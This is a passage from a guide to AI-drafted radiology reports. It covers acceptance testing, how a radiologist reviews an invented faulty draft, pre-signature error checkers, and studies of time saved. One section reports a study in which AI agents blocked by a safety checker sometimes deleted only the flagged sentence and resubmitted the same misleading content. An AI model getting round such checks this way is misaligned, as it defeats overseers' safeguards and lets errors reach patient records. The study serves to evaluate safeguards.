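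The department tests the system on 300 consecutive studies from recent months, so that the sample has the usual mix of normal, abnormal and poor-quality images. The vendor must not have used these studies for training. The sample will contain few rare emergencies, so the department adds a second set chosen to include them. Lim and colleagues had only nine pneumothoraces in their sample. AIRead detected seven, which is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%. If a system detects all 30 pneumothoraces in a set, its sensitivity is probably above 90%. The department should report results for the second set separately, because its error rate doesn't measure how often the system errs in routine work.

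Testers should split results by the conditions most likely to cause problems, such as the use of portable X-ray units, the presence of tubes, and whether the patient has an earlier study. Results from small subgroups are only weak evidence of safety. If a test finds no serious errors in 50 portable radiographs, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

**Error grades.** Many studies use RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale, which separates understandable misses from unacceptable ones and marks whether each is clinically significant. For an acceptance test, clinical significance is more useful than whether the miss was understandable, since a missed pneumothorax harms the patient even if it was hard to see.

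| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No error | The draft agrees with the images |
| 1 | Harmless | The draft mentions normal heart size twice |
| 2 | Could change care | The draft omits a small nodule that needs follow-up |
| 3 | Could cause serious harm if nobody corrects it | The draft misses a large pneumothorax |

Two radiologists should grade each draft against the images, and a third should settle disagreements. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists gave AI reports the same risk category only 55% of the time, so one grader's opinion could decide whether a system passes. The graders should also grade the original reports in the same way, without knowing which reports the AI drafted. Later CT scans can help the graders where they exist, although CT shows some abnormalities that aren't visible on a plain X-ray.

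Testers need to count omissions and false findings separately. In a study of heart angiograms, *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, raters found invented findings about as often in AI reports (17%) as in the operators' reports (14%). But they judged 24% of the AI reports unacceptable, almost always because the AI had missed a serious narrowing, compared with 12% of the operators' reports.

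Failed drafts also count. If the software produces no draft for 10 of the 300 imaging studies, leaving those 10 out would make its performance look better than it was. Huang and colleagues rated the handling of failures as a high or serious concern in all 68 technical studies they assessed for it.

**Limits and sample size.** The department should write down its limits before anyone sees a result. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a grade 3 error. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

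`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099`

If a test finds no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. In a department that reads 50,000 chest radiographs a year, that could mean 500 drafts with a serious error. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without one.

A rule that allows no serious errors can also reject good systems. A system with a true serious error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one such error in 300 cases. Radiologists might fail the test too, judging by the critical errors in the original reports in the MAIRA-X study. The department could instead compare drafts with human reports, but this takes more cases. If both had a true serious error rate of 3%, it would need roughly 900 of each for an 80% chance of showing that the drafts are no more than 2 percentage points worse. A small practice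 may have to pool its test with others or accept a looser limit.

The department should stop the test immediately if a draft appears under the wrong patient's number or reaches the health record unsigned. It should restart the test if the vendor updates the model, because the earlier cases tested different software. It should not end the test early because the results look good, since the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without one.

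Extending a test after a bad result makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. Suppose a system makes serious errors in 1% of cases. It has about a 4.9% chance of passing a test that allows no serious errors in 300 cases, and about the same chance of passing one that allows a single serious error in 475. But if the department starts with the first test and switches to the second after seeing an error, the system's chance of passing rises to about 7.5%. A department that wants the option to extend the test has to set stricter limits at the outset.

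### Testing the report the radiologist signs

Even a well-run test of drafts leaves out the radiologist, whose corrections decide what reaches the patient. In simple terms:

`errors in signed reports = draft errors × share not corrected + errors added during review`

Suppose system A makes a serious error in 5% of drafts and radiologists correct 80% of those errors. That leaves serious errors in 1.0% of signed reports. System B makes a serious error in 2% of drafts, but its errors are more plausible and radiologists correct 40% of them, which leaves 1.2%. System B does better when the drafts are tested alone, but more of its signed reports contain serious errors, even before counting any errors added during review.

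Software that detects abnormalities but does not write reports has shown a similar reversal. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, several radiologist-AI pairings became less accurate for pleural effusions and lung nodules because false positives increased.

Once a system's drafts pass testing, the department can release it to a few radiologists and test the reports they sign. It could randomly assign studies to be read with or without a draft, then have other radiologists grade the signed reports without knowing which ones began as drafts. Counting edits would be easier, but it can't replace this grading because a radiologist may leave a draft unedited either because it was correct or because they missed its mistake, and only rereading the images can show which.

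## Reviewing, correcting and signing a draft

A drafting system that passes its tests will still produce some wrong drafts. The radiologist's review is the last chance to correct them before a doctor acts on the report.

Published guidance covers parts of this review. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' communication standard, approved in 2010, sets out what a finished report should contain and how to proofread it, but it predates AI drafts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) addresses AI drafts. However, it is a review article for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and its rules for checking drafts are the author's own judgement and have not yet been tested. The remaining steps below are inferred from the kinds of error that drafts contain.

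### The review in order

1. Check the patient, the study and the earlier images. The name, identification number, examination and date in the draft should match those on the images. The time matters too if a patient in intensive care has had several X-rays in one day. The Canadian standard requires these details in the report and treats comparison with earlier examinations as part of the work where possible. Checking them first is a matter of reasoning, since a draft that belongs to another patient isn't worth reading further.
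2. Read the images, if possible before looking at the draft. The radiologist then has an independent opinion to compare it with. This order rests on reasoning about automation bias, not on either document.
3. Compare the draft with the images line by line. Elnaeem advises tracing every number, side, finding, comparison and recommendation to the images, the measurements or the earlier report, and deleting any sentence that has no such source.
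4. Look for what the draft leaves out. This step is reasoning. A line-by-line check cannot reveal an omission, because there is no line to check. The radiologist goes back to the doctor's question and to places where abnormalities are easy to miss, such as the tops of the lungs and the area behind the heart.
5. Verify sides, measurements, negations and comparisons again. Elnaeem's list includes all of these except negations, which the Canadian standard covers indirectly by asking radiologists to look for accidentally deleted words. The separate pass is reasoning.
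6. Reconcile the findings with the impression. The Canadian standard tells radiologists to look for conflicting statements. Each important finding should have a counterpart in the impression, and each statement in the impression should have a finding behind it.
7. Add clinical context and advice. Under the Canadian standard, the report should answer the doctor's question or explain why it can't, and recommend more imaging only when appropriate. The standard discourages blanket disclaimers, such as a statement that a mammogram does not exclude cancer.
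8. Sign. The Canadian standard prefers the radiologist who dictated a report to sign it. Nobody dictates an AI draft, so the nearest equivalent is that whoever read the images signs. That person becomes responsible for every sentence, including the unedited ones.

### A draft with four errors

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department after four days of cough and fever. Since that morning he has also had a sharp pain on the left side of his chest. The doctor orders a chest X-ray and asks about pneumonia and pneumothorax. The hospital has no earlier images of him. The software produces this draft:

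> **Comparison:** Chest radiograph, 3 March 2026.
>
> **Findings:** Patchy opacity in the left lower lobe. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal and unchanged.
>
> **Impression:** No acute abnormality.

The radiologist finds the invented comparison at the first step, because the PACS holds no study from 3 March or any other date. After checking that the man has no images under another number or at another hospital, the radiologist deletes the comparison and the word "unchanged", which depends on the same nonexistent study.

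On the images, a thin white line runs along the top of the left lung, close to the chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. The line is the edge of a slightly collapsed lung, and the dark strip outside it is air. The draft does not mention this pneumothorax. The radiologist has a second chance to notice the omission when checking the draft against the doctor's question. In the Canadian standard's own example, if the doctor wants to rule out a pneumothorax, the report should state "there is no evidence of pneumothorax". A draft with no statement either way is therefore incomplete, whatever the images show.

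The opacity is in the right lower lobe, which appears on the left of the image. The radiologist confirms the side from the technologist's marker and from the heart, most of which normally lies on the patient's left. The man's left-sided pain makes this left-right error easier to miss because it seems to fit an abnormality on the left.

The impression contradicts the draft's own findings, since a new opacity in a man with a fever is an acute abnormality. This is the only one of the four errors that a reader could find from the draft alone. The corrected report reads:

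> **Clinical information:** Four days of cough and fever. Sudden left-sided chest pain today. Pneumonia or pneumothorax?
>
> **Comparison:** None available.
>
> **Findings:** Small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung, with the lung edge about 1 cm from the chest wall. No shift of the heart or windpipe. Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion. Normal heart size.
>
> **Impression:** 1. Small left pneumothorax, a likely cause of the chest pain. 2. Right lower lobe opacity, probably pneumonia. Recommend a repeat radiograph in six weeks to confirm that it has cleared.
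>
> **Communication:** I informed the emergency doctor by telephone at 14:35.

The sentence about the heart and windpipe is new. A shift in their position would suggest that the trapped air was building up pressure, which is an emergency.

### Editing, discarding or rereading

The radiologist could correct this draft phrase by phrase, but little of it would remain. Dictating a new report is probably quicker and less likely to leave in a stray "unchanged". Editing makes more sense when the radiologist has already read the images and finds one or two isolated errors.

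Elnaeem's stricter rule treats a single fabricated measurement or finding as reason enough to reject the whole draft, because it shows that the rest is not trustworthy. This argument is stronger for an image-to-text draft, in which one model wrote every sentence, than for a findings-first draft, in which a false nodule from one detector is weak evidence against a measurement from another.

A radiologist who read the draft before the images and only later noticed a serious omission has reason to doubt the rest of their reading, because discarding the draft does not undo its influence. The safest response is to close the draft and go through the images again from the beginning, or to ask a colleague to do so, even though this uses up any time the draft saved. If a draft describes something the patient cannot have, such as a pacemaker in a man who never received one, it may belong to another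 patient. The department then has to find out whose it is and whether that patient also has the wrong draft.

Proofreading a fluent draft is in one respect harder than writing a report, because the radiologist has to look for evidence against a sentence that already sounds finished instead of starting from the image and describing what is there. Dictation errors are often easy to spot because a misheard word makes nonsense, but a draft that says "left lower lobe" instead of "right lower lobe" still reads smoothly. Elnaeem warns that invented measurements and swapped sides can be missed in a superficial proofread for this reason, but gives no figure for how often this happens. The American College of Radiology's column on AI drafts treats efficient proofreading as a skill that many practising radiologists still need to develop.

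### How correcting a trainee differs

Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, compared residents' drafts of breast imaging reports with the senior radiologists' final versions. GPT-4o summarised the differences in 5,000 pairs of reports and then estimated from the summaries how common each problem was:

| Problem in the resident's draft | Share |
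|---|---|
| Unclear or ambiguous description | 35% |
| Inconsistent medical terminology | 32% |
| Omitted key finding | 28% |
| Missing or incorrect BI-RADS category | 12% |
| Inappropriate or absent follow-up advice | 8% |
| Relevant clinical history left out | 5% |
| Lack of structure | 5% |

These figures are rough. They add up to 125%, so the categories presumably overlap, and a language model produced them by reading its own summaries. The team also treated the final report as correct without checking the images. If a resident saw something real and the senior radiologist wrongly deleted it, the comparison would count the finding as the resident's error.

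The study does not give an overall discrepancy rate. In its second part, eight radiologists and residents judged 100 pairs, but the team had left out pairs with nearly identical versions, so the results cannot provide that rate. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, cite an error rate of roughly 3% to 5% for radiological interpretations in general, not for trainees' drafts. These figures therefore do not show whether AI drafts need more or less correction than a resident's.

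If the breakdown is roughly right, supervising residents only partly prepares a radiologist to check AI drafts. The two most common problems were in the wording, where AI drafts tend to be strong. Lingshu, the chest X-ray model, wrote clear prose but missed every pneumothorax. A supervisor used to correcting wording could find little to correct in such a draft and sign it.

A resident asked why a draft mentions pneumonia may point to a faint shadow, repeat something the emergency doctor said, or admit to guessing. A vision-language model can also answer, but its answer is more generated text and may be as unfounded as the draft.

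The supervisor also knows the resident's track record. Acceptance testing gives software a track record too, but a single update can make that record obsolete. A resident who has missed a small pneumothorax will probably look harder for the next one, but correcting an AI draft doesn't change the model unless the vendor later trains it on the corrections.

### Software that checks the report before signature

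Some checks can run automatically when the radiologist is about to sign. The simplest are fixed rules, such as the flag for unsupported comparisons suggested earlier, which would have caught the invented study of 3 March.

Contradictions between the findings and the impression are harder for fixed rules to detect. Warr and colleagues trained small language models to find them in reports on PET/CT, a scan that combines images of metabolic activity and anatomy. They took 3,000 unseen real reports and altered only the impressions, for example by swapping left and right or substituting another patient's impression. A model with 15 million parameters flagged 94.7% of the altered reports and 5.8% of the originals. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, flagged 84.6% of the altered reports and 14.2% of the originals with its best prompt. After the team trained Llama on the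 task, it matched the small model's overall accuracy, so training mattered more than size.

Errors are much rarer in practice than in this test, where almost three-quarters of the reports contained one. If 20 in every 1,000 reports had a contradiction, the small model would catch 19 and raise 57 false alarms at the rates above, so three in four warnings would be wrong. Some of those false alarms might be real errors, because the team assumed all the original reports were consistent.

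*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report Error Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce false alarms by having language models process each report in three passes. On 1,000 hospital reports, this cut the number needing human review from 192 to 88. The cost, including the reviewers' pay, fell from $9.72 to $5.58 per 1,000 reports. The team concluded that the method caught errors as well as before.

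Text checks would not find the wrong side or the missing pneumothorax in the example, because nothing in the draft contradicts either mistake. RAD-LINTER, which compares a report with an image classifier's scores, is meant to catch errors like the missing pneumothorax. It outperformed keyword rules because it could interpret wording. The two did about equally well when the classifier gave a finding a high score and the report denied or omitted it (97.4% correct for RAD-LINTER and 98.2% for the rules). When the report hedged, the rules were right only 64.7% of the time. They also wrongly flagged 24.4% of the reports that agreed with the classifier's scores, compared with 0.6% for RAD-LINTER.

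The main test in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* included no pneumothorax cases, and the classifier gives one score per finding and does not distinguish left from right. The developers revised the training after an early version scored 51% to 59% on the same test, so the final result may be somewhat inflated.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested rules combined with a language-model checker on AI agents, which are language models that look up records and write entries through software tools. The agents did not draft reports from images, but as with AI-drafted reports, software writes text for a patient's record and the text is checked before it gets there.

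The agents had three tasks: recording whom the department had told about a finding, preparing the radiology part of a cancer treatment meeting, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up. The team invented 48 cases and wrote a second version of 43 of them that included a misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side. Six agents attempted all 91 versions under three arrangements, for 1,638 runs in total.

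In the basic arrangement, the agents needed only the ordinary system permissions. The next arrangement added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The last also used a language model to look for overstated certainty, wrong negations, contradictions and omissions. Three radiologists had decided in advance how serious each case's typical error would be.

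| Checks before each entry | Runs with a high-severity error | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | None made |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Fixed rules and language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

With rules alone, the rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, but this could be chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. Adding the language model cut the rate by another 3.5 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.3. Both figures are averages from an exploratory analysis of the six agents, and no single agent showed a clear benefit.

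With both checks in place, agents were blocked unnecessarily 404 times in 546 runs. They revised their entries and carried on, with no detectable loss in the share of tasks they completed correctly. A radiologist would have to read each warning, and might soon start dismissing them all if about three needless ones appeared for every four reports.

In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a high-severity error remained, for instance because the agent removed the blocked statement but resubmitted the misleading content. A radiologist could do much the same by fixing only the highlighted sentence and signing, so a warning is a reason to check the whole report again.

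Even with both checks, 17.4% of the runs with misleading information ended in a high-severity error. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and more than half of their false statements cited it. Rules can confirm that a letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that it is correct. Eminovic and colleagues tried a larger model as the checker with two of the agents, and it did no better. The cases were synthetic, in German and without images, so the error rates do not apply to routine reporting.

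### What to record about the AI draft

For each disagreement with AI output, Elnaeem recommends recording the tool and its version, the output, the human reader's findings, the action taken and the reason for it. In the example, the entry would include the original draft, the missed pneumothorax, the wrong side and the decision to discard the text. Filling this in by hand for every minor edit would be impractical, so the reporting software should log edits automatically and prompt for a reason only when the radiologist makes a significant change.

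The American College of Radiology's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The text put to the council calls for standardised logs of accepted, rejected and overridden AI output. It leaves each practice to consider whether radiologists should state in the report what the AI found and whether they agree with it, and notes that some US states may require this by law. A standard line such as "AI-assisted draft, reviewed by the radiologist" is transparent, but it does not help the doctor decide how to treat the patient.

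The same text advises against permanently storing AI output that no qualified user has incorporated into normal reporting. A department that stores rejected drafts for audit should therefore keep them out of the patient's record, where a doctor might mistake one for a report.

### Urgent findings and errors after signing

The radiologist should tell the referring doctor about the man's pneumothorax before the written report arrives. Under the Canadian standard, radiologists should contact the referring doctor directly, in person or by telephone, when a finding may need immediate treatment. NORCAL Group, a liability insurer, summarises similar advice from the American College of Radiology, with pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen and a significantly misplaced tube as examples. Radiologists cannot rely on the software's alerts for this, because software that missed the pneumothorax will not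 send one. The study may also have waited longer on the worklist because the software missed the finding.

Suppose instead that the radiologist had corrected the other three errors but missed the pneumothorax and signed the report. A colleague notices the error the next morning. The signed report stays in the record, and the radiologist attaches an addendum, a dated addition that corrects or extends it. The Canadian standard covers changes between a preliminary and a final report but has no procedure for errors in a report that is already final. NORCAL Group's summary lists later review of a final report among the situations that call for faster communication. The rest of the procedure described here is inference.

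The telephone call comes first, because the doctor may have sent the man home. The addendum could then read:

> **Addendum, 7 October 2026, 09:20:** The original report did not mention a small left pneumothorax, which is visible on the radiograph of 6 October. Corrected impression: 1. Small left pneumothorax. 2. Right lower lobe opacity, probably pneumonia. I informed the emergency doctor by telephone at 09:05.

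The addendum identifies the omission and gives the corrected impression in full, so a doctor who reads only the addendum still gets all of it. The man may already have read the original report online, so someone also has to tell him about the change. If the software's stored draft also missed the pneumothorax, the department should record a software error as well as a reading error, and check whether the same software version has missed other pneumothoraces.

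## Measured effects on reading time and report quality

AI drafts save time only if radiologists can check and correct them faster than they can write reports themselves. Researchers have timed this in working departments and in reader studies, which are experiments where radiologists report a fixed set of cases. Most studies found that drafts saved time, but the estimates range from about 8% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from how each team measured the saving.

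### The Northwestern deployment

The most detailed evidence from clinical use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, a different group from the Huang team that reviewed 101 studies, report it in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025). From November 2023 to April 2024, an image-to-text model drafted reports on plain X-rays of all parts of the body. It used the current images, one earlier imaging study and a short prompt that included the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. Each draft took a median of three seconds. Radiologists could open a template containing the draft or report in their usual way.

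The team identified 11,980 studies that radiologists had reported with a draft and without a trainee. It compared these with the same number of the same radiologists' most recent studies from before they first used the model, with the same mix of chest and other X-rays. Twelve radiologists read the chest studies and 15 read the others. The team used a control group of radiologists from the same sections, who did not use the model, to check whether reporting was getting faster anyway.

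Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds (15.5%), from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The control group's times did not change significantly. Leaving out any one radiologist made little difference to the result. The paper gives a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, but its test statistic (z = 2.29) implies a margin of about 25 seconds, so the true average saving could be from about 4 to 55 seconds.

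The paper's estimate of the total saving is also inconsistent. It reports a saving of "over 63 documentation hours" and a drop from 79 to 67 shifts. Those 12 shifts, at eight hours each, are 96 hours, close to the 98 hours that saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 studies would give. Saving 63 hours would mean about 19 seconds per study.

Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which were which or who had written them. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (P = .41) or text quality (P = .06). The review could still have missed a modest increase in serious errors. If 3% of ordinary reports contained one, a simple comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. The number of addenda correcting errors was also almost the same, with 16 before drafts were used and 17 with them.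 Radiologists add these only when someone notices a mistake, so the count leaves out errors that nobody found.

The Northwestern team did not randomly assign studies to be read with or without a draft, so its results cannot show that the drafts caused all of the time saved. Radiologists chose when to use the template. If they chose it more often for simple studies, or abandoned it when the draft was poor, the drafts would look more useful than they were. The team matched chest X-rays with chest X-rays, but these can still differ in difficulty. The control group accounts for changes that affected all radiologists, but not for changes specific to those who adopted the model. Eight of the 14 authors reported patent applications.

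### Using the drafts to flag pneumothorax

Northwestern also tested whether a program could use the drafts to identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt attention. The program excluded patients whose pneumothorax was expected, such as those who had just had chest surgery. It ran in the background from February to April 2024 and sent no alerts to clinicians.

Of 97,651 studies, the program flagged 78, about one a day, and 56 of those contained a pneumothorax. The team then searched the final reports and found 33 cases that met its criteria and had led a radiologist to contact the clinical team. The program had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be from the mid-50s to the high 80s. In eight of the nine cases the program missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain.

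About 28% of the flags were wrong, even with a specificity of 99.9%, because almost no one in the sample had the condition.

The flags appeared a median of 24 seconds after the imaging study, while radiologists' notifications took a median of 24.5 minutes. An emergency department discharged one patient after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, then called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented the discharge, but the research did not measure whether alerts would change care.

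### Two reader studies that may overlap

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham led two reader studies of chest X-rays. The first appeared in *Radiology* in March 2025. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists reported 758 X-rays from the public PadChest collection, first without AI and then with AI drafts. Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormalities in the outline of the middle of the chest and from 77.7% to 87.4% for those of the lining of the lungs.

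Two thoracic radiologists scored the reports. The median quality score was 4.5 out of 5 both with and without drafts, but the distribution of scores was statistically significantly better with them. Any improvement was therefore probably confined to a minority of reports. One of the five readers, who distrusted the drafts throughout, became slower.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* gives the readers' sensitivity without drafts as 54.2% to 80.7%, which also left room for improvement. Because every reader did the session with drafts second, practice could account for some of the gain in speed. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

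The second study, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* (*JACR*) in September 2025, also had five radiologists and used 756 public chest X-rays. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, about 25%. The radiologists had AI drafts throughout, and Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* confirms that the time fell over the course of the experiment. The result therefore measures how much faster the radiologists became at using drafts, not the difference between reading with and without AI.

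Over the same period, the share of drafts the radiologists accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. They may have learned when the model was reliable or started checking less carefully. The researchers wrote that the growing acceptance "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and doubted that the changes were large enough to matter clinically.

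The two studies may not be independent. Each had five readers and two assessors, and the numbers of public X-rays differ by only two. The coverage doesn't establish whether the studies shared readers or cases. The models have different names, AIRead from Soombit.ai in the first study and KARA-CXR from Kakao Brain in the second, but they may be related. AuntMinnie credits KARA-CXR version 1.0.0.3 to Soombit.ai, while a Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, credits the same version to KakaoBrain. Until the relationship between the studies is established, it is safer not to treat the second as confirming the first.

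### CT scans

A CT scan contains far more images than an X-ray and usually needs a longer report, so a draft could save more typing but also takes longer to check. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this with one radiologist and two residents, who each reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader had a draft for half the scans and a standard normal template for the rest. The median time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with a draft.

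One reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, but the median fell slightly, which suggests that a few scans took much longer. Signed reports contained about eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 reports without, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports rather than from the scans, and the team had it add one to three errors to half of the drafts. The other half were probably better than a real system's drafts, so the study shows how radiologists might work with fairly good ones. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, the maker of a2z-Drafter.

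Northwestern has since extended its system to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results prepared for the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting. The analysis included 52,230 studies, mostly of the brain, abdomen and pelvis, and compared reports written using AI drafts to the same radiologists' earlier reports. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, with no difference in the rate of addenda. The design has the same weaknesses as the X-ray study, and a conference abstract gives fewer details to check.

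The longest follow-up comes from two Beijing hospitals. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analysed 185,044 reports by 74 radiologists. The software found and measured lung nodules and wrote text about them, so it drafted only part of each report. The team compared the change in chest CT with the change in other CT scans, for which radiologists had no such help:

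`effect = (chest after − chest before) − (other after − other before)`

At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, average drafting time for chest CT fell from 9.22 minutes to 6.63 in the second year after the software arrived, while the average for other scans went from 7.36 to 7.39. Subtracting the change for other scans from the change for chest CT gives an effect of −2.62 minutes, compared with the published estimate of −2.66. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had only one year of follow-up, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.90 minutes, which could be due to chance.

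Liu and colleagues also give a combined result, an increase of 0.86 minutes, but this is probably misleading. Changgung supplied 79% of the chest scans before the software arrived, and Anzhen supplied 75% afterwards. Chest reports had always taken longer at Anzhen, so the change in mix raised the average even though Anzhen's radiologists were getting faster.

The researchers suggest that radiologists need time to learn the software and that Anzhen's more experienced staff adapted sooner. That is plausible, but the analysis found no significant effect of seniority, and two hospitals are too few to separate the effect of experience from other differences between them. The data also cover only the junior radiologist's first version, not the senior radiologist's review.

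### A randomised study in three hospitals

Bai, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI drafts (*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, 2026). For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group reported the same chest X-ray, and a senior radiologist then reviewed both reports and issued the final one. This design avoids two problems in the Northwestern study, because radiologists could not choose which cases to read with a draft and both groups read the same cases during the same period.

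Average reporting time was 18.3% shorter with AI drafts (120.6 seconds) than without them (147.6 seconds). The reduction was similar, at 16.4%, for X-rays with three or more findings. Expert reviewers gave the reports an average quality score of 4.36 out of 5 with drafts and 4.12 without. Scores also varied less with drafts, so the drafts may have helped most with reports that would otherwise have been weak.

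The published confidence interval for the time saved, 19.2 to 34.8 seconds, is probably too narrow. The analysis treats the 296 pairs of reports as independent, but only 20 people wrote them, so one unusually slow radiologist could have affected many pairs.

Possible overdiagnosis from the drafts is a more important concern. Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% without drafts, a difference of about 48 patients on the same images. The researchers attribute the increase to greater confidence and give the example of "possible bilateral bronchitis" becoming "bilateral bronchitis". The comparison does not show how many of the extra diagnoses were correct, because it used a senior radiologist's signed report as the reference rather than an independent test such as CT.

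The main trial excluded patients with previous chest X-rays. This avoided the invented comparisons described earlier but left out much of a department's routine work. All participants were residents with one to three years' experience, so the result may not apply to senior radiologists.

Randomised trials of other AI tools have not always found a benefit. Sridharan and colleagues cite a trial of emergency patients where software that helped interpret chest X-rays did not significantly change workflow.

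### Free text, empty forms and prefilled forms

Structured forms can save time even without AI. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the form from that of AI. Six residents and two medical students reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: typing free text, filling in an empty form, and checking a form that AI had filled in. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

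| | Free text | Empty form | AI-prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Agreement with experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 18.2 s | 11.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Time looking at the report | 11.4 s | 4.8 s | 3.6 s |

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The form accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and AI for the other 12. Among the four more experienced readers, AI saved under five seconds, which could be due to chance. A company that compares its prefilled form with free text would therefore attribute to AI time savings that come mostly from the form.

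The improvement in accuracy came from the AI, since the empty form made no significant difference. But the model alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers who used it. The researchers had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it.

Every reader used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, with at least two weeks between sessions, so practice may explain some of the gains. The free-text reports were typed, and dictation might have been faster. The model was also trained on X-rays from the same hospital, which probably improved its performance.

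Sridharan and colleagues also tested findings-first drafting with eight experienced radiologists in Singapore. The software listed its findings, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each one before it went into a template. Across 1,054 chest X-rays, the median time from opening a study to finalising the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

This 73% reduction is hard to interpret. The radiologists reread the same X-rays after a four-week break and had to use the tool the second time. The PACS recorded the times in the first session, and the AI platform did so in the second. The first-session medians are nearly all exactly 2 minutes, which suggests that the PACS rounded to whole minutes. Radiologists rejected at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, so they did not simply accept the output, but the study did not assess accuracy.

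A third approach is to suggest text while the radiologist writes. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays with and without suggestions. Writing time fell by 7.8%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It fell by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted most of the suggestions.

### The results compared

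| Study | Design | Readers | Cases | Time per report | Quality or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern X-rays | Cohort, before and after | 12 for chest, 15 for other X-rays | 23,960 | 189 to 160 s | No significant difference |
| Hong, *Radiology* | Without drafts, then with | 5 | 758 | 34.2 to 19.8 s | Better for some findings |
| Hong, *JACR* | Drafts throughout, start against end | 5 | 756 | 25.8 to 19.3 s | Stable for normal X-rays, varied for abnormal ones |
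| Acosta and colleagues | Crossover, simulated CT drafts | 3 | 20 | 573 to 435 s | No significant difference |
| Northwestern CT | Cohort, before and after | Not stated | 52,230 | 5.7 min saved | Same rate of addenda |
| Liu and colleagues | Chest CT against other CT | 74 | 185,044 | 2.66 min saved at one hospital, no saving at the other | Not measured |
| Bai and colleagues | Randomised | 20 | 296 | 148 to 121 s | Higher quality scores, more pneumonia diagnoses |
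| Khoobi and colleagues | Three methods in fixed order | 8 | 35 | 88 to 37 to 25 s | Better with AI |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Without AI, then with | 8 | 1,054 | 120 to 32 s | Not measured |

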